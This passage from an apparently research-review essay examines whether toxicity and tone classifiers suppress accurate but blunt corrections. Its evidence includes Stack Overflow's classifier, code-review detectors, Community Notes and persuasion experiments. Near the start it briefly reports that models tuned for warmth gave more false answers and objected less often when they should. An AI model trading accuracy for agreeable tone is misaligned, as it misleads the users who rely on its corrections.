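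One round of filtering might have a modest effect. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 blunt but accurate corrections and 1,000 courteous falsehoods, and the filter removes 20% of the corrections and none of the falsehoods. The accurate share would fall from 50% to 44%. The 20% comes from a small test by Gligorić and colleagues, in which Perspective wrongly flagged that share of replies to hate speech. It would probably flag a much smaller share of a doctor's brusque remarks about antibiotics, since its scores barely track condescension.

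### Blunt truths and courteous falsehoods

A filter or reward based on tone can discourage accurate text because it is blunt and let through false text because it is courteous.

The evidence for the second is more direct. Warm models gave more false answers than the originals, and in a friendlier voice, though the two teams disagree about how much of the increase is due to warmth. A toxicity classifier would probably pass most of those answers, but neither team ran them through one.

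The closest measurement of the first distortion comes from the version of MisinfoCorrect with only a politeness reward. Its refutation score fell from 0.83 to 0.72, though this was a small program writing about a single subject. The Meta experiment showed that rewarding supportiveness can make a model object less often when it should, but it didn't test whether blunt answers in particular became rarer.

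The claim that toxicity filters teach models to correct people less often is still an inference from two known facts, that classifiers wrongly flag some corrections and that developers have used them to filter training text. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, and count how often each corrects a user's false claim. The filtered copy might correct users just as often, because it could still learn from the courteous corrections that the filter leaves in.

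## Tone moderation in expert communities

Many comments on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, point out what is wrong with someone's code or question. In 2019 the company began using a classifier to find unfriendly new comments, and it has published what its moderators did with the results. This makes the site the best-documented case of a tone classifier used where people have good reason to correct each other.

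### How many comments are unfriendly?

In 2018 Stack Overflow asked its staff to rate comments as fine, unwelcoming or abusive. According to the company's *Welcome Wagon*, 57 employees made 13,742 ratings of 3,992 comments, and the median employee called 6.5% of them unwelcoming. Four employees found nothing unwelcoming, while three objected to more than 20% of the comments.

The company published typical examples assembled from parts of real comments. One begins "The code you posted cannot yield this result" and asks for the real code. Another calls the error "self explanatory" and then starts to explain what to check. Neither contains an insult, and both could be technically right.

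Stack Overflow then extended the exercise to 525 people outside its staff: moderators, ordinary registered users, and volunteers who wanted to make the site more welcoming. The median person in these groups called 3.5% of comments unwelcoming. Agreement was low, as it was for condescension in newspaper comments.

Employees and moderators saw the most unfriendliness, and the volunteers saw the least. Users with a high reputation score, which people earn mainly by posting useful questions and answers, objected about as often as users with a low one. These ratings don't support the idea that newcomers take offence at bluntness that experienced programmers accept.

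Users can flag an offensive comment, and the comment is removed if a moderator accepts the flag. In *The Unfriendly Robot*, Punyon and Montrose calculated that moderators had accepted flags on 0.105% of the 83.6 million comments posted between 2010 and 2018. The median outside rater's figure of 3.5% is 33 times as high.

Punyon and Montrose, who founded the company's data science team, suspected that users flagged too few comments. They acknowledge that the raters were told to look for unfriendliness, while people on the site are busy solving problems. The raters also only had to say whether a comment was unwelcoming, whereas flagging one asks a moderator to remove it. A programmer might find "You have conflated at least three problems here" unpleasant and still want it to stay, because it points out a mistake.

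Punyon and Montrose describe most of these commenters as "earnestly trying to help others, even if their tone is off", so the company ruled out suspensions and bans and decided to work on the comments instead. They also argue that later readers may matter more than the person who asked, since dozens or hundreds of people can read a comment. That is a good reason to care about tone, but those readers also lose a correction if a moderator removes it. In *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (2019), researchers argue that informative comments under answers add to what people learn from the site.

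### Training on past flags

The team built its classifier with ULMFiT, a method for adapting a general language model to a new task with few labelled examples. The model first learned the site's language from a few hundred thousand random comments, then learned to separate unfriendly comments from others. The team used every comment that anyone had flagged as offensive for the unfriendly examples, and an equal number of random comments for contrast. The model reached an AUC of 0.93 and labelled 85% of a balanced test set correctly.

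These labels had errors in both directions. Flagged comments counted as unfriendly even if a moderator had declined the flag, and the historical rates imply that moderators had declined nearly a quarter of offensive flags. Some flagged comments were as harmless as "Thank you", and some of the random comments were unfriendly but had never been flagged. The labels did not record whether a comment was technically correct, so if users had often flagged curt but accurate corrections, the classifier would have learned to flag those too.

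The classifier only proposed flags, and moderators made the final decision. Punyon and Montrose objected on principle to letting a machine make final decisions without people. They also had practical reasons. The classifier finds comments that resemble those people flagged before, so it can miss new kinds of unfriendliness, and some of the comments it flagged weren't unfriendly.

### Accepted and declined flags

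The company retrained the classifier after about two months, mainly to reduce false positives. The table compares the two versions. The second version's figures cover the period from its launch until Punyon and Montrose wrote their account.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Start of service | 11 July 2019 | 13 September 2019 |
| Comments posted | 1,715,693 | 4,251,723 |
| Classifier's flags | 15,564 | 35,341 |
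| Accepted by moderators | 6,833 (43.9%) | 25,695 (72.7%) |
| Declined by moderators | 8,731 (56.1%) | 9,646 (27.3%) |
| Users' own flags accepted | 2,942 of 4,870 (60.4%) | 7,523 of 11,810 (63.7%) |

Moderators declined flags from the first version on about one in 200 comments posted, and from the second on about one in 440. Both versions flagged a little under 1% of comments, so the second did better mainly by choosing different comments. Moderators also accepted a slightly larger share of users' flags in the later period, so they may have become a bit readier to accept flags in general, but that could explain only a small part of the 29-point rise in the share of the system's flags they accepted.

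Moderators were deciding whether a comment should stay on the site, so an accepted flag doesn't show that the comment lacked a useful correction. An unfriendly comment can be right, and removing it also removes its technical information. An accepted flag doesn't prove that the comment was unfriendly either, because moderators accepted some flags on comments that deserved removal for other reasons.

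To count the lost corrections, programmers would have to read the removed comments and check whether the same information appeared elsewhere on the page. Punyon and Montrose don't report such a check. If, for illustration, one in ten of the second version's accepted flags removed a useful correction that readers could find nowhere else, that would be about 2,570 corrections, or 0.06% of all comments posted in the period. This share is small, but it could still matter to the people who needed those corrections.

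A declined flag left the comment up, so directly it only took a moderator's time. It would harm the commenter only if somebody acted on the flag anyway, or if the commenter heard about it and was discouraged. Punyon and Montrose don't say whether commenters heard about declined flags. If the site had deleted flagged comments automatically, the 18,377 declined flags would have removed comments that moderators chose to keep.

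The company also introduced a tool that guides people through writing a question. Use of the tool, which removes no comments, was associated with 5% fewer comments overall and 20% fewer unfriendly ones. Clearer questions probably need less correction and irritate people less. However, the company estimated unfriendliness with its own classifier, so the 20% figure depends on which comments that classifier labels unfriendly.

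### Detectors for code review

Programmers also correct each other in code review, where they comment on a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the software. Much of the research concerns open-source projects, whose reviews are public.

Ferreira, Rafiq and Cheng (2022), in *Incivility Detection in Open Source Code Review and Issue Discussions*, cite earlier findings that 7.25% of code review comments and 8.82% of comments on issues (public threads about bugs and requests) were uncivil. They define incivility as an unnecessarily disrespectful tone towards the discussion, its participants or its topics, so scorn for a piece of code can count even if nobody insults its author.

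General toxicity detectors do poorly on code review comments. In *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR*, Sarker, Turzo and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective on 19,651 of them and treated scores above 0.5 as toxic. Perspective found 70% of the toxic comments, but only 45% of the comments it flagged were toxic. One reason for the false positives is that programmers routinely use words such as "kill" and "dead" to describe what happens to a program.

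The team built a specialised detector, ToxiCR, whose best version uses BERT. Its F1 was 88.9%, compared with 55% for Perspective. It still flagged 373 acceptable comments and missed 483 toxic ones. Words with a special meaning in software caused about 40% of the false positives, and programmers making fun of themselves, as in "stupid me", caused another 13%.

Two of ToxiCR's mistakes show that a toxicity detector can badly misjudge how polite a correction is. It flagged "you probably wanted 'die' here", a plain technical correction that mentions a programming command. It did not flag a comment that blamed "uneducated programmers" for misusing a technical term and asked for the right one, which is close to a textbook case of condescending expert correction.

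In everyday use, a larger share of the comments ToxiCR flags would probably be acceptable. The team selected comments partly by their Perspective scores, and about 19% of the sample was toxic. If only 1% of comments were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, ToxiCR would flag about 9 toxic comments and 23 acceptable ones in every 1,000. The number of false positives might be lower, because the sample contained unusually many acceptable comments that a classifier could mistake for toxic ones.

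Ferreira and colleagues examined which tones detectors misclassify. Their BERT model separated civil from uncivil sentences with an F1 of about 0.9, but in code review it misclassified 22% of the civil sentences that had a commanding tone. Six older kinds of model misclassified between 44% and 89% of them. This is the most direct sign so far that a firm tone can itself cause classifier errors. But these error rates are all multiples of one ninth, so the test may have included only nine such sentences, and BERT's 22% may be two errors.

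Changing the setting hurt performance more. Models trained on code review and tested on issue discussions recognised only 29% to 56% of the civil sentences that carried some tone, and classified the rest as uncivil. A detector built for one expert community could therefore flag a lot of acceptable criticism in another. Showing BERT the preceding message didn't help overall, although it corrected the errors on commanding sentences.

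#### Rewriting comments instead of removing them

A tool could also offer politer wording. Anindya, Biswas and colleagues built ToxiShield, a browser extension that detects toxic code review comments and rewrites them (*Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, 2026). Its detector reached an F1 of 97% on the team's own data. The rewriting model scored 95% for changing style but only 67% for preserving content.

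The second score matters more for a correction, because a rewritten comment that no longer identifies the faulty line of code has lost its purpose. The score may exaggerate the loss, though, since removing an insult also changes the content. A programmer could check by comparing the two versions to see whether the rewrite still identifies the same fault.

ToxiShield's detector did far worse in an independent test. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) trained it with the original code and data and ran it on 5,000 GitHub conversations. Its F1 for toxic conversations was 0.148 and its overall accuracy was 84%, which implies that it flagged roughly 660 of about 4,800 acceptable conversations and missed about 130 of some 200 toxic ones.

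The detector often reacted to a single expression of frustration or negative wording. Part of the drop probably comes from applying a tool meant for individual review comments to whole conversations, so the result doesn't show that the original 97% was wrong.

### Language models in place of Perspective

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and general language models are an obvious replacement because a site can describe its own standards in the prompt. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025), a study of bug reports, already paired ToxiCR with a Llama model before labelling threads by hand. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a language-model agent that would monitor the tone of review comments and step in when it found aggression.

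Whether this helps experts who write bluntly depends on how well a model can distinguish bluntness from abuse. The best recent evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, who tested Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on 898 GitHub conversations that people had labelled. The model correctly passed all 696 acceptable conversations but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Its errors are nearly the opposite of those of ToxiShield, which tends to flag too much.

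For their main study, Rahman and colleagues used Ministral, a much smaller model, with a prompt that separates hostility towards people from strong criticism of code. The prompt explains that harsh technical criticism can be acceptable if it remains professional. The study then proceeded in three steps:

1. Ministral labelled 124,757 conversations as toxic or not, and also scored each for features such as hostility to people, hostility to code and rising tension.
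2. A second program used those scores to pick out 1,874 conversations that Ministral was likely to have misjudged.
3. Two researchers read these conversations and corrected the labels where necessary.

The researchers changed 169 of Ministral's labels. The model had labeled 155 toxic conversations as acceptable and 14 acceptable ones as toxic. After the corrections, 946 conversations, or 0.76%, were labeled toxic. This is far below the incivility rates that Ferreira and colleagues cite, but those rates are for comments instead of conversations and use a broader definition.

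The team also checked 200 conversations that Ministral had classified as toxic but the second program had not picked out. Seven were acceptable, and three of these contained comments dismissing another person's suggestion. A model with suitable instructions can therefore still misclassify rejection as abuse, but this seems rare.

These results are encouraging for blunt experts, but Rahman and colleagues didn't select conversations for accurate but harsh corrections, so the 696 acceptable ones may include few of them. A model can also do well on acceptable conversations by rarely calling anything toxic, and Nemotron seems to do this, since it missed half of the toxic ones. Identifying the type of toxicity is harder still. When Anindya and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to sort toxic review comments by type, it reached an F1 of only 42%.

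In Yue's experiments on news comments, Claude Haiku made the opposite error, flagging many harmless comments for addressing someone as "you". The prompt may explain some of the difference, since Yue asked a general question about toxicity that didn't distinguish technical criticism. The models and the comments also differed. A fair comparison would test one model with both prompts on the same blunt corrections.

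In the GitHub data, 0.21% of conversations were toxic when everyone commenting had contributed to the project or helped run it. The share was 1.12% when such people wrote between 40% and 60% of the comments. Abuse therefore seems most common when contributors talk with outsiders, who usually know the code less well. The figures don't show which group was abusive, so a contributor correcting an outsider could be either the abuser or the target.

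### Tone in Community Notes

Community Notes are corrections to posts on the social network X that volunteers write and other volunteers rate. According to X, a note appears publicly on a post if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. A note's tone can affect these ratings, and therefore whether the note appears.

Raters can give reasons for their verdict. The questionnaire in *Supernotes* (2024) groups these reasons into source quality, clarity, relevance, veracity and bias in language. The bias group contains "Neutral or unbiased language", "Argumentative or biased language" and "Opinion or speculation". Meta's Community Notes, a similar programme, also lets raters cite neutral or unbiased language as a reason.

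Raters may choose the tag "Argumentative or biased" because a note sounds combative or because it favours one side, which even a calmly worded note can do. A count of these tags therefore can't show how often raters object to tone alone.

*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that raters use complaints about tone as an excuse when they can't judge the facts. When a claim was harder to check, raters were more likely to say that a note missed key points, but no more likely to call it argumentative or biased.

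Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026), in *Truth with a Twist*, examined how wording relates to ratings across the full public collection of about two million notes. A classifier looked for 23 persuasion techniques in each note. The researchers turned the ratings into numbers, from 1 for "not helpful" to 3 for "helpful", and compared notes with and without each technique using Cliff's delta:

δ = P(note with the technique is rated higher) − P(note with the technique is rated lower)

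The probabilities refer to one randomly chosen note of each kind. A delta of 0 means no tendency either way, and 1 would mean that notes with the technique always received higher ratings.

| Technique | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating a chain of consequences | 0.255 |
| Loaded language | 0.041 |
| Name-calling or labelling | 0.027 |
| Appeal to authority | −0.005 |
| Questioning someone's reputation | −0.023 |
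| Shutting down discussion | −0.025 |
| Guilt by association | −0.088 |
| Patriotic appeals | −0.142 |

Loaded language and name-calling were associated with very slightly higher ratings, and wording that shuts down discussion with very slightly lower ones. Appeals to authority had no detectable effect. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva suggest that people link such appeals to trustworthy, objective writing. The classifier may also have grouped good appeals with bad ones, whose opposite effects could cancel out.

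These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tone, because notes that use name-calling may also differ in subject or evidence. The 23 techniques also don't include condescension. Still, if raters strongly punished every hostile phrase, name-calling should at least have a negative delta.

The study also doesn't settle whether tone affects which notes appear. It measured average ratings, whereas X requires agreement between people with different views before it shows a note. An insulting note that one side rated highly and the other rated poorly could get a respectable average without ever appearing. To find out, researchers would need to compare notes of similar accuracy and topic but different tone, and record which ones X showed.

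Even then, a missing note wouldn't prove that its tone was the problem. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppresses a substantial fraction of helpful notes and is highly sensitive to rater bias, so an expert's accurate, courteous note could still never appear.

### Do experts leave?

A community could lose far more than the removed comments if tone moderation drives away the people who wrote them. A programmer who has one curt comment removed might stop answering questions altogether. But nobody appears to have measured whether knowledgeable people post less or leave after moderators act on their tone, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

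There is evidence that toxic comments lead to the loss of contributors, which moderators are trying to prevent. *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023) examined six language editions and found that both new and experienced editors were more likely to leave after receiving a toxic comment than after a contribution that drew none. On the English edition, 47% of people leave after their first contribution, but only 0.7% leave after their 100th.

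Toxic comments may not cause all of these departures, since an editor who receives abuse in a bitter dispute might leave because of the dispute itself. These comments were also worse than the typical curt correction on Stack Overflow. Still, some of the people who leave may be experts too, so a community that tolerates abuse to keep one knowledgeable person could lose another.

Researchers could use Stack Overflow's system to test directly whether flagging a comment leads its writer to post fewer answers. The classifier proposes a flag when a comment's score passes a threshold, so comments just above and just below it should be very similar. Researchers could follow the people who wrote them for several months and count the answers they post. If those just above the threshold posted fewer, the flags and the removals that followed would be the likely cause. The researchers would also need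 to check whether the flagged comments were correct, to tell whether the site was losing experts or people who give bad advice.

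## Whether tone changes what a correction achieves

The case for removing a blunt correction depends on whether it would change anyone's mind and whether its tone would hurt someone or drive people away. Onlookers may go on believing a false claim, the person who made it may hold to it more firmly, and others may stay out of the discussion. Jigsaw defined toxicity by whether a comment is likely to make someone leave a discussion, so toxicity scores were meant to protect people's willingness to take part. Most experiments on tone have instead measured what onlookers believe.

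### What onlookers believe after a rude correction

In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) showed 610 Americans a simulated Twitter feed with a meme claiming that pasteurising milk "kills the nutrients in raw milk". One group saw the meme without replies, while the other three saw two users correct it in a neutral, affirming or uncivil tone. The replies gave the same facts in every tone, with links to US health agencies. The first neutral reply began "This isn't true", the affirming one "I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true", and the uncivil one "Oh come on, don't be stupid." The second uncivil reply included the phrase "even idiots like you".

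People who saw a correction were less likely to believe that raw milk is more nutritious than pasteurised milk, and the tone made no detectable difference. The second reply also mentioned that pasteurisation protects people from bacteria. Belief that raw milk is safe to drink fell too, whatever the tone.

The first uncivil reply is fairly close to a condescending expert correction, because it adds that "everyone knows" the fact. But participants rated the uncivil replies only 4.08 on average on a seven-point incivility scale, so the result may not apply to real abuse. Each group also had only about 150 people. An experiment of that size would often miss a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation, so it can rule out a large effect of tone but not a modest one.

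*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) had a better chance of detecting a modest effect because its four experiments included 3,226 US adults. Participants read an invented online discussion in which one person spread misinformation and an advocate for science explained what was misleading about it. Three experiments concerned vaccination against a fictitious disease, and the fourth concerned genetically modified food. The researchers made each side's comments neutral or hostile, and in three of the four experiments some participants saw no rebuttal. Participants reported their attitudes and intentions, such as whether they would get vaccinated, before and after reading.

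Schmid and Werner measured the effect of hostility with Cohen's d:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The researchers chose 0.2 as the smallest effect that mattered. At that size, a random reader of the more persuasive version would have a more favourable attitude than a random reader of the other version about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions worked equally well. When the researchers pooled their experiments, most effects of hostility were smaller than 0.2. Misinformation had negative effects when left unanswered, and even a hostile rebuttal reduced the damage.

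Schmid and Werner predicted that hostility would make rebuttals less persuasive by making their writers seem incompetent. Readers did rate hostile writers as less competent, but this barely affected their attitudes. Misinformation also remained persuasive when its writer was rude.

#### Blunt replies from real users

Both of these studies used replies written for the research. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword by reducing the perceived accuracy* (Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) used comments that people had posted on social media, including "Well, this is a blatant lie". The study showed true and false posts to 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany.

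In the UK and Germany, blunt corrective comments lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts by 0.10 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale. In Italy, a single corrective comment next to a supportive one made no reliable difference, but several corrective comments lowered the rating by 0.12 points. The study didn't compare blunt comments with polite ones, so it shows that blunt corrections can work but not whether they work as well as polite ones.

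The same kind of comment also reduced belief in true posts when it called them false. Stoeckel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people became less likely to believe the true claim that tick bites can cause an allergy to red meat after other users wrongly "corrected" it. A site that keeps blunt corrections because they persuade people will therefore also keep some that persuade people of something false.

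The effect of any one correction is small. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK. Short corrections from other users reduced belief in false posts, and willingness to share them, by between 0.01 and 0.17 points on four-point scales, and most of these reductions were not statistically significant. British participants had hardly believed the false posts, so there was little to correct. Removing one curt correction therefore probably does little harm to each reader, although the harm could add up across thousands of readers.

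### An agency's name and a stranger's credentials

In *Using expert sources to correct health misinformation in social media* (2017), Vraga and Bode tested whether a correction works better when it comes from a recognised expert source. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, they showed 1,384 people a simulated Twitter feed containing a false story about the Zika virus. The correction contained the same information whether it came from an ordinary user, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or both.

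| Who corrected the story | Effect on belief in it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary user | No reduction |
| The CDC | Reduction |
| An ordinary user, then the CDC | Larger reduction than with the CDC alone |
| The CDC, then an ordinary user | Smaller reduction than with the CDC alone |

Correcting the story didn't damage the CDC's credibility. The ordinary user failed here, whereas ordinary users did change people's minds in the milk experiment. Those users came in pairs and linked to official sources, which may have made up for their lack of standing.

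Later evidence on whether the source of a correction matters is mixed. Altay and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which corrections by experts worked better than those by non-experts, but they add that experiments varying only the source tend to find that content matters more than source. In one such experiment, corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects.

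Even the Zika result doesn't show that saying "I'm a physician" would make a stranger's correction more effective. Many readers already know the CDC and have some opinion of its reliability, and they can check whether a message comes from its account, but they have only the stranger's word for the medical credential.

*Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* (2020) tested a self-description of this kind. A health forum post opened with one sentence presenting its author as either a scientist or a lobbyist. The stated profession made no detectable difference to how much readers trusted the author or believed the advice. Readers did rate the lobbyist slightly lower on every measure, so one sentence may have been too weak to produce a clear result. The experiment also compared two professions, whereas someone correcting a stranger chooses between mentioning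 a profession and leaving it out.

Readers found the author more manipulative and less sincere when the post used positive rather than neutral language. A friendly tone can therefore make readers suspicious, at least when someone is giving health advice to strangers.

### How the corrected person reacts

Onlookers have less at stake than the person being corrected in public. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, tried to put people in that person's position. They showed 2,228 Americans up to 28 real headlines, half of them false, and asked after each whether they would share it. Once participants chose to share a false headline, they had to imagine receiving a public reply. This happened to 1,589 of them (71%).

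The reply had two sentences, and the researchers varied each separately:

- The first sentence was either direct ("it's definitely not true") or hedged ("it might not be true").
- The second cited the fact-checking site Snopes. It said either simply that the headline was false, or that it came from a website that makes up stories on purpose.

People found the hedged replies less aggressive and more polite, with regression coefficients of −0.30 and 0.19 on seven-point scales. Judging from the standard errors, each coefficient is probably half the difference between the groups, so the differences would be about 0.6 and 0.4 points.

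The politer, hedged replies achieved little more than the direct ones. A little over a third of participants said they would write back, with no reliable difference between the two wordings. On average, participants said the headline now seemed less accurate to them, whichever wording they saw. Crowd workers rated how far each participant's written response accepted the correction, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses to hedged replies scored slightly higher (coefficient 0.06), but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding detail to the replies didn't help either, and participants didn't find the detailed replies more informative.

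Martel and colleagues found no evidence that style matters, but they warn that their estimates are too imprecise to show that it is irrelevant. They also tested only one hedge, which may have sounded too unsure. Hedging both softens the tone and weakens the claim, and these could have opposite effects that cancel out. People who imagine being corrected may also react more calmly than people who are corrected in front of their friends.

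#### Polite corrections on Twitter

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment on Twitter, reported in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*. They used automated accounts that looked human to publicly correct 2,000 users who had shared one of 11 false political articles. A typical correction, quoted in MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, began "I'm uncertain about this article" and linked to a fact-check on Snopes.

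In the next 24 hours, the quality of the news sources that users retweeted fell by about 1%, the partisan slant of the content they retweeted rose by just over 1%, and the toxicity of its language rose by about 3%. If the 3% is a relative increase, an average toxicity score of 0.20 would become about 0.206. There was no similar change in the tweets that users wrote themselves.

David Rand, one of the researchers, infers that a public correction distracts people. They spend little time on a retweet, and embarrassment may keep them from thinking about accuracy. The effects were slightly larger when the correcting account appeared to share the user's politics, so partisan hostility doesn't seem to be the cause.

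These corrections were polite and hedged, so the experiment shows that politeness doesn't prevent every bad reaction. MIT News raises the possibility that highly argumentative corrections could have even worse results. That is plausible, but testing whether bluntness harms the person corrected would require sending blunt corrections as well.

In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025) examined how users responded to such corrections, apparently in the same experiment. The team delivered only 1,456 corrections, partly because Twitter's security systems interfered. Before correcting some users, the accounts followed them and liked three of their tweets.

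Among users who seemed to share the account's politics, these gestures raised the share who responded by 6.6 percentage points. Responses that resisted the correction rose by 5.2 points. Positive responses, such as deleting the false tweet, rose by 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two increases could also be due to chance, so the gestures may have encouraged both kinds of response. Corrections often get no response, and Martel and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of those they received.

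### Trust in experts who seem arrogant or humble

A rude correction might succeed but make its author less convincing later, as the lower competence ratings in Schmid and Werner's experiments suggest. In *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks (2019) similarly found that people rated speakers in a scientific debate as less trustworthy, and their information as less credible, when the speakers used aggressive phrases such as "really dumb methodological mistakes" instead of neutral ones.

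Those judgements are consistent with the small effects on attitudes to vaccination, because a reader can dislike a speaker and rate the message lower yet still take in the facts. But an expert who corrects people every week depends on being believed the next time, and an experiment with a single exchange can't measure whether that happens.

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on intellectual humility, the awareness that one's own knowledge may be limited or wrong. Participants read articles about invented scientists. In one version, a colleague said the scientist was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In another, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

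| Topic of the research | Described as humble | Neutral description | Described as lacking humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments for long COVID | 6.43 | 6.17 | 5.62 |
| Talking across political divides | 6.46 | 5.98 | 5.33 |
| Plant-rich diets | 6.28 | not tested | 5.30 |

People trusted the humble scientists most, but compared with the neutral description, a lack of humility lowered trust more than humility raised it. In the diet experiment, 36% of those who read about a humble scientist asked for information on changing their diet, compared with 21% of those who read about one who lacked humility.

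These articles described the scientist's character but didn't let readers judge her own words. Koetke and colleagues tested a scientist's words directly in a further experiment, in which 679 people read an interview with a scientist who recommended taking a break from social media. In some versions the scientist showed personal humility, for example by describing a change of mind. In others the scientist discussed the limits of the study's methods or results.

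None of this raised overall trust, which was already above 6 out of 7 in every version. Describing limits reduced belief in the research. The average rating was 5.39 for the neutral interview, 5.02 when the scientist discussed limits of the method and 4.89 for limits of the results. The larger drop is about half a standard deviation. Personal humility left belief almost unchanged, at 5.32.

Koetke and colleagues describe the lower belief as a backfire, but it might be a sensible response, since people who learn that a study has weaknesses should rely on it less. Lower belief becomes a problem when the facts are settled. An expert who expresses doubt about whether antibiotics cure flu, just to sound modest, may leave readers less sure that they don't. These results favour experts who state the fact firmly, admit having been wrong before, and show no contempt for the other person.

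### Who stays in the conversation

A rude correction might also affect how readers see the rest of a discussion. In the milk experiment, people who saw the uncivil replies rated the original meme as less civil than did people who saw it without replies. If rudeness in one comment makes the comments around it look worse, a few contemptuous experts could make a forum seem hostile to someone who has never posted there. Stack Overflow was thinking of such readers when it worried about newcomers.

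Bode and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether an uncivil tone leads people to disengage. Simulated feeds are poorly suited to testing this, because the researchers paid participants to finish and kept them on the page for at least 15 seconds, while a real reader can leave at once.

Evidence from real discussions can at least show which posts attract abuse. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's moderation model to score about 1.4 million Reddit posts and 12.9 million comments on them, and treated anything above 0.5 as toxic.

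About 8% of the posts were toxic, 53% received at least one toxic comment, and 6% fell into both groups. Roughly three quarters of toxic posts therefore received a toxic comment, compared with about half of the other posts. Nearly nine in ten of the posts that drew toxic comments were not toxic themselves, so a filter that removed every toxic post would leave most of them in place.

Among controversial posts, those with more hedges tended to receive less toxic comments (a correlation of −0.16). The correlation was weaker for expressions of gratitude (−0.06) and stronger for questions (−0.44). Seckin and colleagues write that such language increases a post's resistance to toxicity, but these correlations don't establish that the language is the cause. People who write "thank you in advance" are often asking for help, and a request for help gives readers less to attack than an opinion does.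 The posts also started conversations rather than correcting anyone, so the study doesn't show whether adding "I think" to a doctor's correction would prevent an angry reply.

Bode and colleagues advise people to correct misinformation in whatever tone they find most comfortable, provided they supply the facts. This helps onlookers, because people who have to sound warm may not post a correction at all, but it could be bad for a forum that wants people to return. Asking the writer to reword a rude correction, as *El País* does when it warns writers before they post, could help both onlookers and the forum if the writer agrees. If the writer gives up instead, onlookers see the false claim unanswered, which was worse than a hostile reply in Schmid and Werner's experiments.
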